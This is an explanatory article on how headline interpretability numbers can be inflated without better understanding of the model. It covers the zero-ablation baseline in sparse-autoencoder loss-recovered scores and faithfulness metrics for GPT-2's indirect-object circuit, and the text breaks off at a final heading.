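# How reported interpretability numbers can rise without better understanding of the model

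## What interpretability numbers measure and what it means to inflate one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs, by examining the numbers the network computes along the way. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, and nobody knows in advance what procedure those weights will carry out. So researchers propose explanations, for example that certain components copy a name from earlier in the sentence, or that a certain pattern of internal numbers stands for French text. They usually rate an explanation with one score, the headline number. In an abstract, they might report that an explanation preserves 95 percent of a model's performance, or that a detector is right 97 percent of the time.

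A headline number can go up because the explanation got better, or because the researchers built, measured or counted something differently. A decision that raises the number without adding to what anyone knows about the model is an inflating choice, whether or not anyone intended that effect.

### Inside a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. The vector after any layer can therefore be written as the starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). This running total is called the residual stream. The updates come from attention heads, which mostly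 carry information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

Single entries of an activation are hard to read. One neuron may respond to academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text alike, an example that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, use to motivate the standard remedy. The usual account is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation $x$ as

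$$\hat{x} = W_D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E) + b_D$$

The matrix $W_E$ and the offset $b_E$ turn $x$ into a much longer vector. ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero, and $W_D$ and $b_D$ turn the result back into a vector the size of $x$. Each entry of the long vector is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_D$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a weighted sum of the active latents' directions, plus $b_D$. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on latent activity. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given token. The number of latents, called the dictionary size, exceeds the number of entries in $x$ because the dictionary has to hold all the concepts that the model represents in that smaller space.

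Another kind of explanation is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task, such as completing a sentence about a span of years with an end year later than the start year. They test the claim by ablation, which means replacing part of the model's internal activity, and see what changes. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside it, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate the circuit itself.

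A probe is a small classifier. Researchers collect a model's activations on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, and train the probe to tell the two apart.

### Four kinds of headline number

Reconstruction scores compare $\hat{x}$ with $x$. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the average squared distance between activations and their reconstructions to the average squared distance between activations and their mean. Always predicting the mean scores 0 and perfect copying scores 1. A network that passes its input through unchanged also scores 1 but explains nothing, so researchers report the score next to L0, the average number of latents active on one token (typically 20 to 200). Full explained variance at a low L0 would show that a few directions from the dictionary are enough to rebuild each activation in the test text, but not whether those directions mean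 anything to a person or whether the model computes with them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct perfectly and offer no insight. It would amount to a lookup table, with a latent for every activation it might receive. They call the trade-off between sparsity (low L0) and fidelity (good reconstruction) "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating an autoencoder. Their results support this. The Matryoshka design, which learns concepts at several levels of generality at once, does worse than some rivals on that trade-off, yet in the usual L0 range it has the best scores on five of the eight metrics they ran.

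Preserved-behaviour scores put the explanation in place of the real computation and look at what the model then does. For an autoencoder the common version is loss recovered. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and the score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

where the three losses come from running the model with the reconstruction, with the activation ablated, and untouched. A score of 1 would show that the later layers predict as well from $\hat{x}$ as from $x$, averaged over the test text. Nobody need be able to read a single latent for that to happen. The score also depends on $L_{\text{ablated}}$, and there is no one way to ablate: Karvonen and colleagues set the activation to zero, a harsh baseline that can flatter whatever stands in for it, while Barez and colleagues also allow the mean activation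 or random noise.

For circuits, the equivalent measure is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The whole model, counted as a circuit, is perfectly faithful, so size matters here as L0 does for autoencoders. A small circuit with perfect faithfulness would be a real finding, but it might still not be the mechanism the intact model uses, because ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They took circuits of equal size from four automatic search methods on four language-model tasks and compared them in pairs. They ablated by resampling, which means filling the excluded connections with activations from another prompt. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the more faithful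 circuit matched the full model's answers less often on fresh prompts.

Some disagreement between the faithfulness score and the check on fresh prompts is to be expected, because the score compares whole probability distributions, the check uses only the answers, and a tiny shift in probability can flip an answer. But when Geng and colleagues restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, the wrong preference reversed in 96, which suggests that the ablation itself is part of the cause.

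Readability scores rate how well a plain-language description fits a latent. Usually, a language model writes the description from passages where the latent is active, then uses it to predict which unseen passages will activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for SAEBench's automated interpretability score, which is the share of those predictions that are correct. A simulation score is instead the correlation between predicted and actual activity, token by token. For a fuzzing score, the language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. A perfect score would show that the description predicts the latent's activity on the tested passages. A latent that is active only on the word "the" could get a perfect score, and so could one that has no influence on the model's output.

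A judge can score well without using the description if the way the passages are built reveals the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing autoencoders. The site had cut most of the activating passages so that the strongest activation sat on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the judging. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code. Under a more cautious assumption about where the marks fell, the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880. The result doesn't show that the language models used this shortcut, and they mostly didn't follow it in the few items where it gives the wrong answer.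 SAEBench's passages carry no marks, so the shortcut doesn't arise there.

Detection scores, such as accuracy and AUROC, measure how well a probe detects a property from a model's activations. Accuracy is the share of examples the probe classifies correctly. It can mislead when one class is rare, because a probe that labels every example negative is 99 percent accurate if 1 percent of the examples are positive. AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the chance that the probe ranks a randomly picked positive example above a randomly picked negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A perfect score would show that the property can be read from the activations on that data, but not that the model uses it. The probe could also be detecting something that happens to accompany the property in those examples.

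Detection scores can also get so close to their maximum that they barely distinguish one autoencoder from another. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained autoencoders on synthetic activations made from a known set of directions. Probes using 16 latents scored above 0.99 on almost every autoencoder, but the average similarity between learned and true directions, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

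### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they thought no single score was enough. The suite has eight metrics in four groups. Concept detection includes probes on one or a few latents and a check for absorption, where a latent for words starting with S, for example, fails to activate on some of them for no apparent reason. Interpretability is the automated score described above, and reconstruction is loss recovered. The other four metrics measure disentanglement, which is roughly whether changing a few latents alters one thing without affecting related ones. They ran the suite on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, and they advise against merging the results into one figure because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide the trade-offs.

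Chanin describes SAEBench as the de facto standard, but his audit found problems with two of its disentanglement metrics. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned an unwanted association, such as profession with gender, and measures how much switching off a few latents reduces it. On the synthetic data, a dictionary that was correct by construction scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the latents for one class damages only that class's probe. When the test switched off 500 latents, the score fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

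### When a choice inflates a number

To test whether a decision about what to build, measure or count inflates a number, a researcher can change only that decision and score again, keeping the model and what the explanation tells a person about it the same. If the number rises, the decision caused the rise.

The rise has to be larger than chance would produce, and that threshold varies a lot between metrics. Chanin scored one unchanged autoencoder five times with different random seeds and used the spread to calculate how far apart two single runs must be for the difference to be more than noise. The threshold was 0.016 for the automated interpretability score, but 0.086 for spurious correlation removal with 500 latents switched off.

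van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, ran something close to this test on readability scores. They kept the latents the same and varied the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the language model that writes the description, and the wording. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance in scores. The design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7 percent (they compared only three designs, so a more varied set might have had a larger share). This is mostly scatter and not yet inflation, since a fresh draw can lower a score as easily as raise it. It becomes inflation when somebody draws several times and reports the best result, or when a convention pushes the number the same way every time.

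The test is clearest for decisions that affect only the scoring. A bigger dictionary or a different layer changes the explanation itself, so what a person learns from it has to be checked separately. Barez and colleagues propose having people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation, then measuring the difference in how often they are right. If the headline number rises but that difference stays the same, the rise doesn't reflect better understanding. Human studies are expensive, and in practice researchers often rely on weaker evidence.

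Researchers can inflate interpretability numbers in five main ways. They can measure loss recovered or faithfulness against an unusually damaging ablation, or enlarge the dictionary until it reconstructs almost anything. They can evaluate the tool on text much like its training text, or try many layers and report only the one that scored best. They can also leave out the prompts, tokens or latents where the explanation does badly.

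Inflation is different from fraud. An inflated number is usually correct, and anyone who repeats the stated procedure will get it again, whereas a fraudulent number never came from that procedure. Inflation also differs from honest error. Nobody defends a bug in the scoring code once it is found, but most choices that inflate a number are conventions with decent reasons behind them. A real improvement also raises the number, but it should still be visible when the baseline, the text or the layer changes. Publication incentives are a separate problem, since they can skew a literature even when every number in it is correct.

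Whether a choice misleads depends on the claim the number is used to support. If a latent is active mainly on computer code, scoring its description on code is appropriate for the claim that the description fits the latent where it is active. The same score is too high as evidence that the dictionary's descriptions hold up on text in general. van der Ben and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a latent may score differently on Wikipedia because it is specialised, but they add that this can't explain the instability they found between two collections of general web text. Picking the best of thirty layers for a probe is a reasonable way to find out whether a property is readable anywhere in the model, provided the result is checked on fresh data, but it gives a poor estimate of how accurate a detector will be in use.

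## A GPT-4 autoencoder that scores 98.2 percent: the zero-ablation baseline

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents that OpenAI researchers trained on GPT-4's residual stream, at a layer five sixths of the way through the model. The paper reports two measures of how well GPT-4 predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activation. The autoencoder recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to zero ablation. With the autoencoder in place, GPT-4 did about as well as a language model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

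Both figures describe the same drop in performance, but a reader who saw only the first would think the autoencoder had captured nearly everything GPT-4 does at that layer, while one who saw only the second would think it had missed a great deal. The OpenAI team preferred the second. They put the 98.2 percent in a footnote "for completeness" and warned in the main text that even a very poor explanation can score high against a zero baseline. The case is useful mainly because one paper contains both numbers. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs*, a 2025 paper on reducing this drop, cites the 10 percent figure as its example of how much reconstructions degrade a model's performance.

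### Why the denominator decides the score

The formula for loss recovered can also take this form:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The fraction divides the extra loss that the autoencoder causes by the extra loss that the ablation causes. The autoencoder does not affect the ablation's loss, so a more destructive ablation raises the score of every autoencoder that causes any extra loss.

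In an invented example, an autoencoder adds 0.18 to a model's loss. The same autoencoder on the same model scores 98.2 percent if zero-ablation adds 10 to the loss, 96.4 percent if it adds 5, and 91.0 percent if it adds 2.

Zeroing the residual stream is about as destructive as an ablation can be. It erases everything the earlier layers computed at every position, including which tokens are in the text, so the later layers can't recover the information through attention. Almost any reconstruction that carries some information about the text will look like a large improvement by comparison.

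*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports the losses behind its scores, and they show how much this matters. The paper introduced the Gated SAE, which separates the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of how active they are, and compared it with ordinary autoencoders at several places in Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. The untouched model's loss was 2.54 throughout. The table gives five of the paper's autoencoders, with the extra loss calculated from the published figures.

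| Where the autoencoder sits | Loss with reconstruction | Loss with zeros | Extra loss from the autoencoder | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 3.44 | 30.36 | 0.90 | 96.8% |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 3.48 | 19.59 | 0.94 | 94.5% |
| Residual stream, layer 27 | 3.51 | 12.45 | 0.97 | 90.3% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 2.553 | 2.588 | 0.011 | 76.4% |
| Attention output, layer 27 | 2.43 | 3.08 | −0.11 | 121.0% |

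The three residual-stream autoencoders increase the model's loss by nearly the same amount, but their scores range from 90.3 to 96.8 percent, almost entirely because zeroing hurts the model more at layer 13 than at layer 27. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.45. Zeroing layer 27, the last one, produces exactly that loss. Zeroing layer 13 gives a loss of 30.36, far worse than guessing, because the later layers receive an input that never occurs in normal use and assign high probability to wrong tokens. A score measured from that baseline gives the autoencoder credit for reducing the loss from 30.36 to 12.45, which requires no information about the text.

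The zero baseline isn't lenient everywhere, though. Zeroing a single MLP block's output at layer 13 adds only 0.045 to the loss, because the rest of the residual stream remains. An autoencoder there that adds 0.011 scores 76.4 percent. The residual-stream autoencoder at the same layer adds more than 80 times as much to the loss but scores 20 points higher, so ranking the two by loss recovered would put the more damaging one first.

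The autoencoder in the attention row had so few active latents on average that its L0 rounds to 0.0, so its output was a constant on nearly every token. This explanation contained almost nothing, yet it scored 121 percent, where 100 percent is perfect, because the model predicted the test text better with the constant than with the real activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues investigated and found that their autoencoders' training text differed from Gemma's own training data, and that replacing the activation at this site with its mean lowered the loss.

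### The exchange under the Gated SAE post

The baseline came up in the comments on the paper's Alignment Forum announcement of 25 April 2024. Leo Gao, who was working on autoencoders at OpenAI, asked whether there was a reason to use zero ablation as the baseline. In his own experiments, ablating to zero had made the loss extremely high. He guessed that GPT-2 would "recover" 90 percent of GPT-4's loss on this scale, although it has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. He suggested a compute-based measure instead, and the GPT-4 autoencoder paper, of which he is the first author, later used one.

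His GPT-2 comparison explains how 98.2 percent and 10 percent can both be right. A language model's loss falls slowly as its training compute grows, so a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss only slightly. On a scale that starts at the loss of a model broken by zero ablation, all working language models, good and bad, score near the top.

Two co-authors, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, mostly agreed with him. Nanda replied under the Gated SAE post that he thought the zero baseline was "pretty sketchy" and that he preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. Conmy didn't think it was a great baseline either. He said they had used it mostly for continuity with earlier work by Anthropic, and because it is a bit easier to explain than mean ablation. He added that a revised version of the paper, due within hours, would include all the raw losses so that anyone could rescale the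 scores.

Nanda's one real defence was that the paper compares Gated SAEs with ordinary ones, and the choice of baseline is irrelevant for that purpose. He was right about the ranking, because for a given site and text, dividing every autoencoder's extra loss by the same number can't change the order.

The zero-ablation baseline can change how big a difference looks, and here it made an improvement look smaller. At layer 13 of the residual stream, an ordinary autoencoder with an L0 of 14.3 scored 96.77 percent and a Gated one with an L0 of 13.1 scored 99.25 percent, a gain of about two and a half points. But the Gated autoencoder increased the raw loss by only 0.21, less than a quarter of the ordinary one's 0.90.

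Keeping the zero-ablation baseline for continuity with earlier papers makes sense when the papers study the same site in the same model. Otherwise, the formula has a different denominator in each paper, so two scores of 97 percent can stand for very different increases in loss.

### Other measures and what they cost

Mean ablation also removes all information about the particular passage, but it gives the later layers a more normal input, so it should usually do less harm than zeros and produce a stricter score. However, as Conmy noted, researchers have to specify which text the mean comes from, and readers have to know that choice. The score is also meaningless where mean ablation lowers the loss, as at the attention output in the last row of the table, because the denominator is then negative.

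Researchers can also skip the baseline and report the raw change in loss. This is simple and anyone with access to the model can check it, but Gao and colleagues point out that such numbers are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Few people know offhand whether an increase of 0.2 is small or serious, and the answer depends on the model, since it takes a lot of compute to reduce a strong model's loss by the last few tenths.

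A second weakness of raw loss change is that it counts only the probability of the correct next token, so an autoencoder could redistribute probability among all the other tokens without affecting it. KL divergence detects this because it measures how far the whole set of predicted probabilities has moved from the original, with 0 meaning no change. An autoencoder can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *ScopeSAE* (2026) presents an autoencoder that makes the model's loss slightly lower than the original. With 64 active latents, its KL divergence is 495, compared with 109 for a TopK autoencoder, a common design that keeps only the largest few latents on each token. Two older designs score above 650. The paper treats the higher divergence as a side effect of sharper predictions, not as a defect. That is reasonable if the aim is better prediction, but an autoencoder is meant to reproduce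 what the model computes, so even a change that improves the model's predictions makes the reconstruction less faithful.

Compute-equivalent loss, the measure behind the 10 percent figure, expresses the damage in terms of training compute, which is more intuitive. Researchers fit a curve of loss against training compute for a family of models, then find the point on the curve where the loss equals that of the model with the autoencoder in place. Conmy objected that this takes a lot of compute, since the measure can't be calculated from the autoencoder alone. Gao answered that smaller models take little compute compared with the big one and that many model series already include some. Nanda liked the idea but thought it was hard to get the scaling curves precise enough. Outsiders also can't check the curve for a closed model like GPT-4.

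The 10 percent figure is much more informative than 98.2 percent about how much predictive performance the reconstruction loses. But it doesn't mean that the autoencoder captured a tenth of GPT-4's knowledge or concepts. Two models with the same average loss can be good at different things, and a model with a damaged layer may fail in ways that a smaller, intact model doesn't.

None of these measures is good enough alone. Raw loss change together with KL divergence is probably the best default, since both take little compute and neither depends on how much the chosen ablation damages the model. Compute-equivalent loss is worth adding where a suitable family of models exists.

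### The zero baseline after 2024

SAEBench kept the zero baseline in 2025 despite the criticism. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) used the same formula to score autoencoders trained on medical text, for the residual stream at layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models. In the earlier Gemma-7B results, the zero baseline inflated scores most for the residual stream. *Resurrecting the Salmon* mainly used the score to compare its autoencoders with others for the same models, and Nanda's defence applies to that use as long as the test text is the same.

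The baseline is also still used in software. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log on small models, reports that SAE Lens, a library for training and studying autoencoders, normalises its loss score against zero ablation. The log recommends that score as one of the tests an autoencoder should have to pass. A default in a shared library can keep a convention in use for years without anyone deciding in its favour, but this doesn't tell us how many papers in 2026 present the score as a main result.

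### Errors of equal size can do unequal damage

The reason given in the log for using loss-based scores is that reconstruction scores are worse, and there is a good case for that. Explained variance also has a denominator, the total variation of the activations, which can inflate an autoencoder's score in much the same way as a destructive ablation does.

The log includes results for autoencoders with eight active latents per token in the middle layers of two Pythia models. Explained variance was higher in the model with 410 million parameters (0.96) than in the one with 70 million (0.81), but substituting the reconstruction raised the larger model's loss by 77 percent and the smaller model's by 66 percent. The squared error per token was also almost four times as large in the larger model. Explained variance was still higher there because the activations varied about 18 times as much.

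The comparison between the two models isn't good evidence that larger models are harder to reconstruct, because the uncertainty ranges for the two losses overlap and the autoencoders had little training. When *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* gave the smaller model's autoencoder five times as many training tokens, the increase in loss fell from 66 to 33 percent. In a separate check with 32 active latents, ten times as much training reversed the order of the two models. The results do show that an autoencoder can reach an explained variance of 0.96 and still badly damage the model's performance.

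Apart from the problem with denominators, a reconstruction with low squared error can still change the model's predictions substantially, because squared error treats a miss in every direction alike, while the later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Wes Gurnee tested this in March 2024 on autoencoders for GPT-2 small. He replaced each activation with its reconstruction, then with a random point equally far from the original, and compared the effects on the model's predictions. In the residual stream, the autoencoder's errors moved the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as far as the random errors, measured by KL divergence. For attention outputs, the factor was 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suspected that autoencoders were systematically missing something the model uses.

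Later that year, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reran the test in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and got the same result with the same kind of noise. But Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, whereas real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. So they also tried errors that pointed along the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial activations with the same overall statistics as real ones. At equal distance, these errors generally did damage closer to that of the autoencoder's errors than random noise did. The remaining gap varied a good deal between layers and nearly disappeared at layer 6.

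The "worse than random" result therefore depended heavily on what counted as random. This is the reverse of the zero-ablation problem, because an unusually harmless comparison made autoencoders look bad.

Other work suggests that the errors are systematic but not bizarre. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of its length. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), the researchers moved activations step by step towards a target and noted where the model's output changed fastest. This happened around step 41 when the target was a real activation or the autoencoder's reconstruction of one, and around step 52 when the target was random. They still found a small, consistent shift for reconstructions, which they took as a sign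 of some lost information.

Only Gurnee's point about size still holds. The distance between a reconstruction and the original doesn't show how much the reconstruction will hurt the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim's own tests confirm this, because two kinds of noise with the same length had quite different effects on the predictions.

One response is to train autoencoders to reduce the damage directly. End-to-end autoencoders learn to keep the model's output probabilities the same, and they usually have large reconstruction errors that do little harm. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a short round of this training at the end is enough to reduce KL divergence significantly. This helps anyone who needs the model to keep working with an autoencoder inside it, but it may not improve understanding of the model. Lee and Heimersheim expected the latents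 of end-to-end autoencoders to have more influence on the model's output than ordinary latents, and found that they didn't. They matched the autoencoders by L0, which they admit may not be a fair comparison. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that an autoencoder that better preserves the model's behaviour has latents with more influence on its output.

### The disclosure that exposes the choice

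If a paper prints the original loss, the loss with the reconstruction and the loss with the ablation next to the score, readers can see how much the choice of baseline raised the score. The paper should also name the kind of ablation, the layer and site, the evaluation text and, for mean ablation, the text used to compute the mean. Researchers who have calculated loss recovered already have the three losses, so reporting them only adds a few columns to a table. KL divergence takes a little more work, but it detects changes in the model's predictions that don't show up in the loss.

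Readers can use the Gemma-7B tables to recompute the score against a different baseline. The layer-13 autoencoder that scored 96.8 percent drops to 90.9 percent when the zero-ablation loss of 30.36 is replaced with 12.45, the loss from giving every token the same probability. The autoencoder adds 0.90 to the model's loss in both cases.

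## The indirect-object circuit: one circuit, many faithfulness scores

For the GPT-4 autoencoder, the ablation only set the bottom of the scale, so a more damaging ablation raised the score. In a circuit test, the circuit has to work while every other component outputs a substitute value, so a more damaging substitute tends to lower the score. The most studied example is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

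### The task and the 87 percent

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes them. They measured performance by logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the score a model computes for a token before converting scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the model ranks the right name higher in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

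The circuit has 26 attention heads and roughly follows a procedure a person might use: list the names so far, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to steer the name mover heads away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Negative name movers make the right name less likely, and backup name movers mostly copy the right name only when an ablation disables the regular name movers.

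To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with a mean value and left the MLP blocks alone. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, to 3.10:

$$\frac{\text{average logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{average logit difference of the full model}} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} = 87\%$$

"Interpretability in the Wild" uses mean ablation instead of zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's usual output. It takes the mean over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This mean keeps the grammar but not the fact that one name occurs twice. A mean over the original sentences would have kept that fact and given the circuit part of the answer.

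The paper also gives a good reason not to rely on the 87 percent. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, is a cruder explanation but scored 97 percent, with a gap of only 0.1. When Wang and colleagues disabled random sets of heads, or whole groups, in both the model and the circuit, the 26-head circuit stayed much closer to the model than the smaller one did. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09 even for the 26-head circuit, and the smaller circuit did about as badly.

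### Changing the test and keeping the circuit

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied how they scored it. They had compared the methods of seven earlier studies, and no two were the same. The table shows the direction of each effect they found.

| Decision | Original test | Alternative | Score under the alternative |
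|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Heads (nodes) | Connections between components (edges) | Substantially higher |
| Replacement value | Mean | Value from another prompt (resampling) | Lower |
| Token positions | Distinguishes the positions named in the circuit | Ablates at every position | Lower |
| Reference set for the mean | About seven prompts per template | More prompts | Higher |
| Order of the first two names | Both orders mixed | Only sentences with the right name second | Higher |
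| Averaging | Percentage of the averages | Average of the percentages | Substantially higher |

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what one particular component receives. The circuit is a hypothesis about edges, since it specifies which heads feed which others, but the original test ablated nodes. Testing edges removes more of the model, because it also cuts unspecified connections between circuit heads, yet the score went up. The median score was well over 100 percent with edges and the specified token positions, the combination that Miller and colleagues think best represents the original hypothesis.

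The replacement value and the size of the reference set are closely related, because a mean over one prompt is the same as resampling. A mean over a few prompts still reflects the particular names in them, and adding prompts reduces their influence. That probably explains why the score rose steadily as the reference set grew and why resampling scored lowest, though the drop from mean to resampling was statistically clear only for nodes.

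Wang and colleagues' use of mean ablation and specified positions produced higher scores than the alternatives, but ablating nodes, using a small reference set and taking a percentage of averages produced lower ones. These results don't suggest that they chose their method to get a high score.

### Percentage of averages or average of percentages

The last row of the table changes only how the results are handled afterwards, while the model, the circuit and the ablation stay the same.

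Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 88.9 percent. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75 percent and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent.

The percentage of averages is a weighted average, in which each prompt counts in proportion to the full model's logit difference. Here the first prompt has eight times the weight of the second. The average of percentages gives them equal weight, so a prompt on which the full model's logit difference is near zero can dominate the result. Averaging the percentages can also lower the score. With circuit differences of 4 and 0, it gives 50 percent, while the percentage of averages is 88.9 percent. For the IOI circuit, averaging the percentages raised the score substantially.

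### Scores above 100 percent and the spread across prompts

A score above 100 percent means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. The circuit is meant to describe what GPT-2 computes, so a score of 120 percent is as large an error as a score of 80 percent. Some of the excluded components may normally weaken the preference for the right name, in which case the explanation has left out part of the mechanism. The substitute values may also push towards the right name. Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as the absolute gap between the circuit's and the model's logit differences, which counts an overshoot as an error, but a percentage makes it look like a success.

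Overshoots can also cancel shortfalls. A circuit that scores 60 percent on one prompt and 140 percent on another averages 100 percent, although it matches the model on neither. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

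Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied faithfulness scores in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks, including IOI. They found that the extreme percentages usually came from prompts where the full model's own preference, the denominator in the formula, was close to zero. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the outliers are less alarming than they look. In one case, the error relative to the full model's preference rose from 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges to around 80 for a larger circuit.

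Wu and colleagues call this variation largely benign and recommend more leniency towards prompts where the model's preference is weak. Averaging before taking the percentage, as Wang and colleagues did, does this automatically, which is a good argument for that order. But I expect near-zero denominators to explain the outliers better than they explain the wide middle range, because GPT-2 small has a clear preference on most IOI sentences.

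### A toy model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it's hard to tell whether a change in the score reflects the circuit or the test. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of their compiled models reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

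The model has an edge from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the head uses this edge only to get each token's position. Resampling replaces the edge's value with its value from another string. Positions are the same for every string, so the model still works and the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Zero ablation erases the positions and makes the output wrong, so the edge does belong. Both conclusions are correct, because whether the edge belongs depends on the ablation used.

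A mismatch between ablation methods had already caused confusion in 2023, when Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic search methods on compiled models. They treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, but the search methods used resampling or an approximation of it, and they failed to recover the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer and applied all three methods to edges, each recovered it perfectly.

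### When a different score answers a different question

The toy model supports a reply to the charge of inflation, namely that the choice of ablation helps define the question, so two ablations can give different scores without either being too high. Miller and colleagues apply this to IOI. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the question is how the model picks the right name, given that a name comes next.

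This argument is convincing for zero and mean ablation, and partly for mean ablation and resampling. It doesn't work for the size of the reference set, because seven prompts and a hundred prompts estimate the same mean, only more noisily with seven. It also doesn't make nodes and edges equally good options, because a hypothesis about edges should be tested on edges. The order of averaging is a borderline case. Someone might want to know how well the circuit does on a typical prompt, but a few tiny denominators can dominate the average, which makes it a poor measure of that. A score for one order of names is a fair measure for that order, but presenting it as the score for the whole task would be a form of prompt filtering, which a later section covers.

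Even when there is a good reason to change the question, the score is inflated if it is still used to support the original claim. A mean-ablation score supports the claim that, given that a name comes next, these heads mostly select the right one. This is narrower than the claim that these heads are how GPT-2 does the task.

Some evidence for the IOI circuit doesn't depend on ablation scores. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the model detects which name is repeated, so they predicted that repeating the right name too would cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. The error rate was only 0.4 percent when the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, so the added length wasn't the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit,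 but a successful prediction about new inputs is still better evidence of understanding than a few more points of faithfulness.

### Optimal ablation

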